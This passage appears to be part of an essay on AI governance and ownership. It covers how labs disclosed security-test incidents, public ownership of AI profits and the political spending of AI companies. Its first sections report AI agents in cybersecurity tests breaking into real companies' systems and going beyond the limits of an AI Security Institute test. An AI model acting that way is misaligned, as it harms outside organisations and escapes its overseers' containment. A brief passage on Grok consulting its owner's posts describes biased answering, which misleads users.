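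OpenAI and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to disclose the incidents. Hugging Face had already announced the July attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), so OpenAI was unlikely to keep its part secret for long. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have sued if they had discovered the break-ins later.

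Google argued that it did not need to make an announcement because its model had stopped by itself and its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This doesn't fully explain why Google and Anthropic acted differently, because one of Anthropic's three models also stopped by itself once it identified its target as real, and Anthropic disclosed that case too. Google did tell the affected companies (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

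Counting known break-ins would be an even worse way to rank developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. Comparing that rate with other companies' would require similar figures from them. Suppose two companies each had ten such runs, but one reviewed all its records and the other only a fifth. The first would probably find ten and the second about two, so the more thorough company would look five times as dangerous. Many more cases may emerge, since Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

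Public bodies have also had trouble containing agents. On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that agents from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it. It contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August.

The institute was, however, unusually open about its mistake. According to The Record, it named the models in its report, gave the number of incidents and the times of detection, and promised an independent review, while Irregular's account lacked comparable detail. The institute may find it easier to be candid because it has no customers to lose. But it tests models rather than developing them, and a government laboratory building its own secret model might have published nothing.

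Irregular says that developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. It does not blame this schedule for the mistake, but more time would have allowed more checks. A non-profit or public laboratory might have accepted a slower test if it had no close rival, but would probably have wanted results just as quickly if it was competing to be first.

The developer's preferences would matter less if the law required reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue for better rules on sharing information, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called in August for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. With a fixed deadline, Google would have had to report on the same schedule as Anthropic, regardless of what either company thought its mission required.

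### Who gets rich and who gets heard

A successful AI company makes its shareholders richer, and most people own few shares or none. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10% of American households hold almost 90% of the shares and mutual funds that households own, while the poorer half hold about 1%.

Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion in profit and pays 21% of it in federal tax. If American households owned the company in those proportions, the richest tenth would gain about $71 billion and the poorer half less than $1 billion. If the government owned the company and divided all the profit equally, every American would get almost $300, and the poorer half would receive $50 billion.

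A government could also share the money without owning the company, by taxing it more heavily and paying out the proceeds, though high taxes might discourage investment. Competition also turns some of the profit into lower prices for users. The comparison assumes that a state-owned company would be just as profitable, which it might not be if officials chose its managers for their loyalty.

A charitable stake like the OpenAI Foundation's also changes where the money goes, but a small board controls that money, and neither voters nor the people the foundation hopes to help can replace the board.

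Organisational form has a more direct effect on political spending. An American charity may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying. A company can spend as much as it likes on lobbying and on groups that campaign independently of candidates. If OpenAI had remained only a charity, it could not have paid for election campaigns, though its staff could have done so with their own money.

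Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so that legal form does not indicate which side a company's money or leaders will support.

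Size may be a better guide to how much a company spends on politics. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, compared with less than $2 million for OpenAI and less than $1 million for Anthropic, according to their official filings. A young developer of any form is likely to spend more on politics as it grows and attracts more government attention.

The owner of a popular chatbot can also influence people through the chatbot's answers. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to stop this. Users could catch the problem partly because they could see some of Grok's reasoning and compare Grok with other companies' models.

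State ownership would give this influence to officials who already control the police, the army and the tax system. Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon about military uses of its models because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and income. The staff of a government laboratory could object or resign, but nobody outside the government could withhold the model. But voters can remove an elected government, and they have no say over Anthropic's founders or Meta's controlling shareholder.

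Oil gives some idea of what happens when a government owns a very valuable resource. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that a government with plenty of oil money needs less tax from its citizens and can ignore more of their demands. A government that owned transformative AI might also need less of its citizens' labour. But Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved much of its oil income in a public fund and remained democratic.

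Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares but does not run the companies, which suggests that a public fund could hold shares in AI developers and receive part of their profits without controlling them. However, a government that owned such shares would have a financial reason to regulate the developers lightly, since stricter safety rules could reduce its income.
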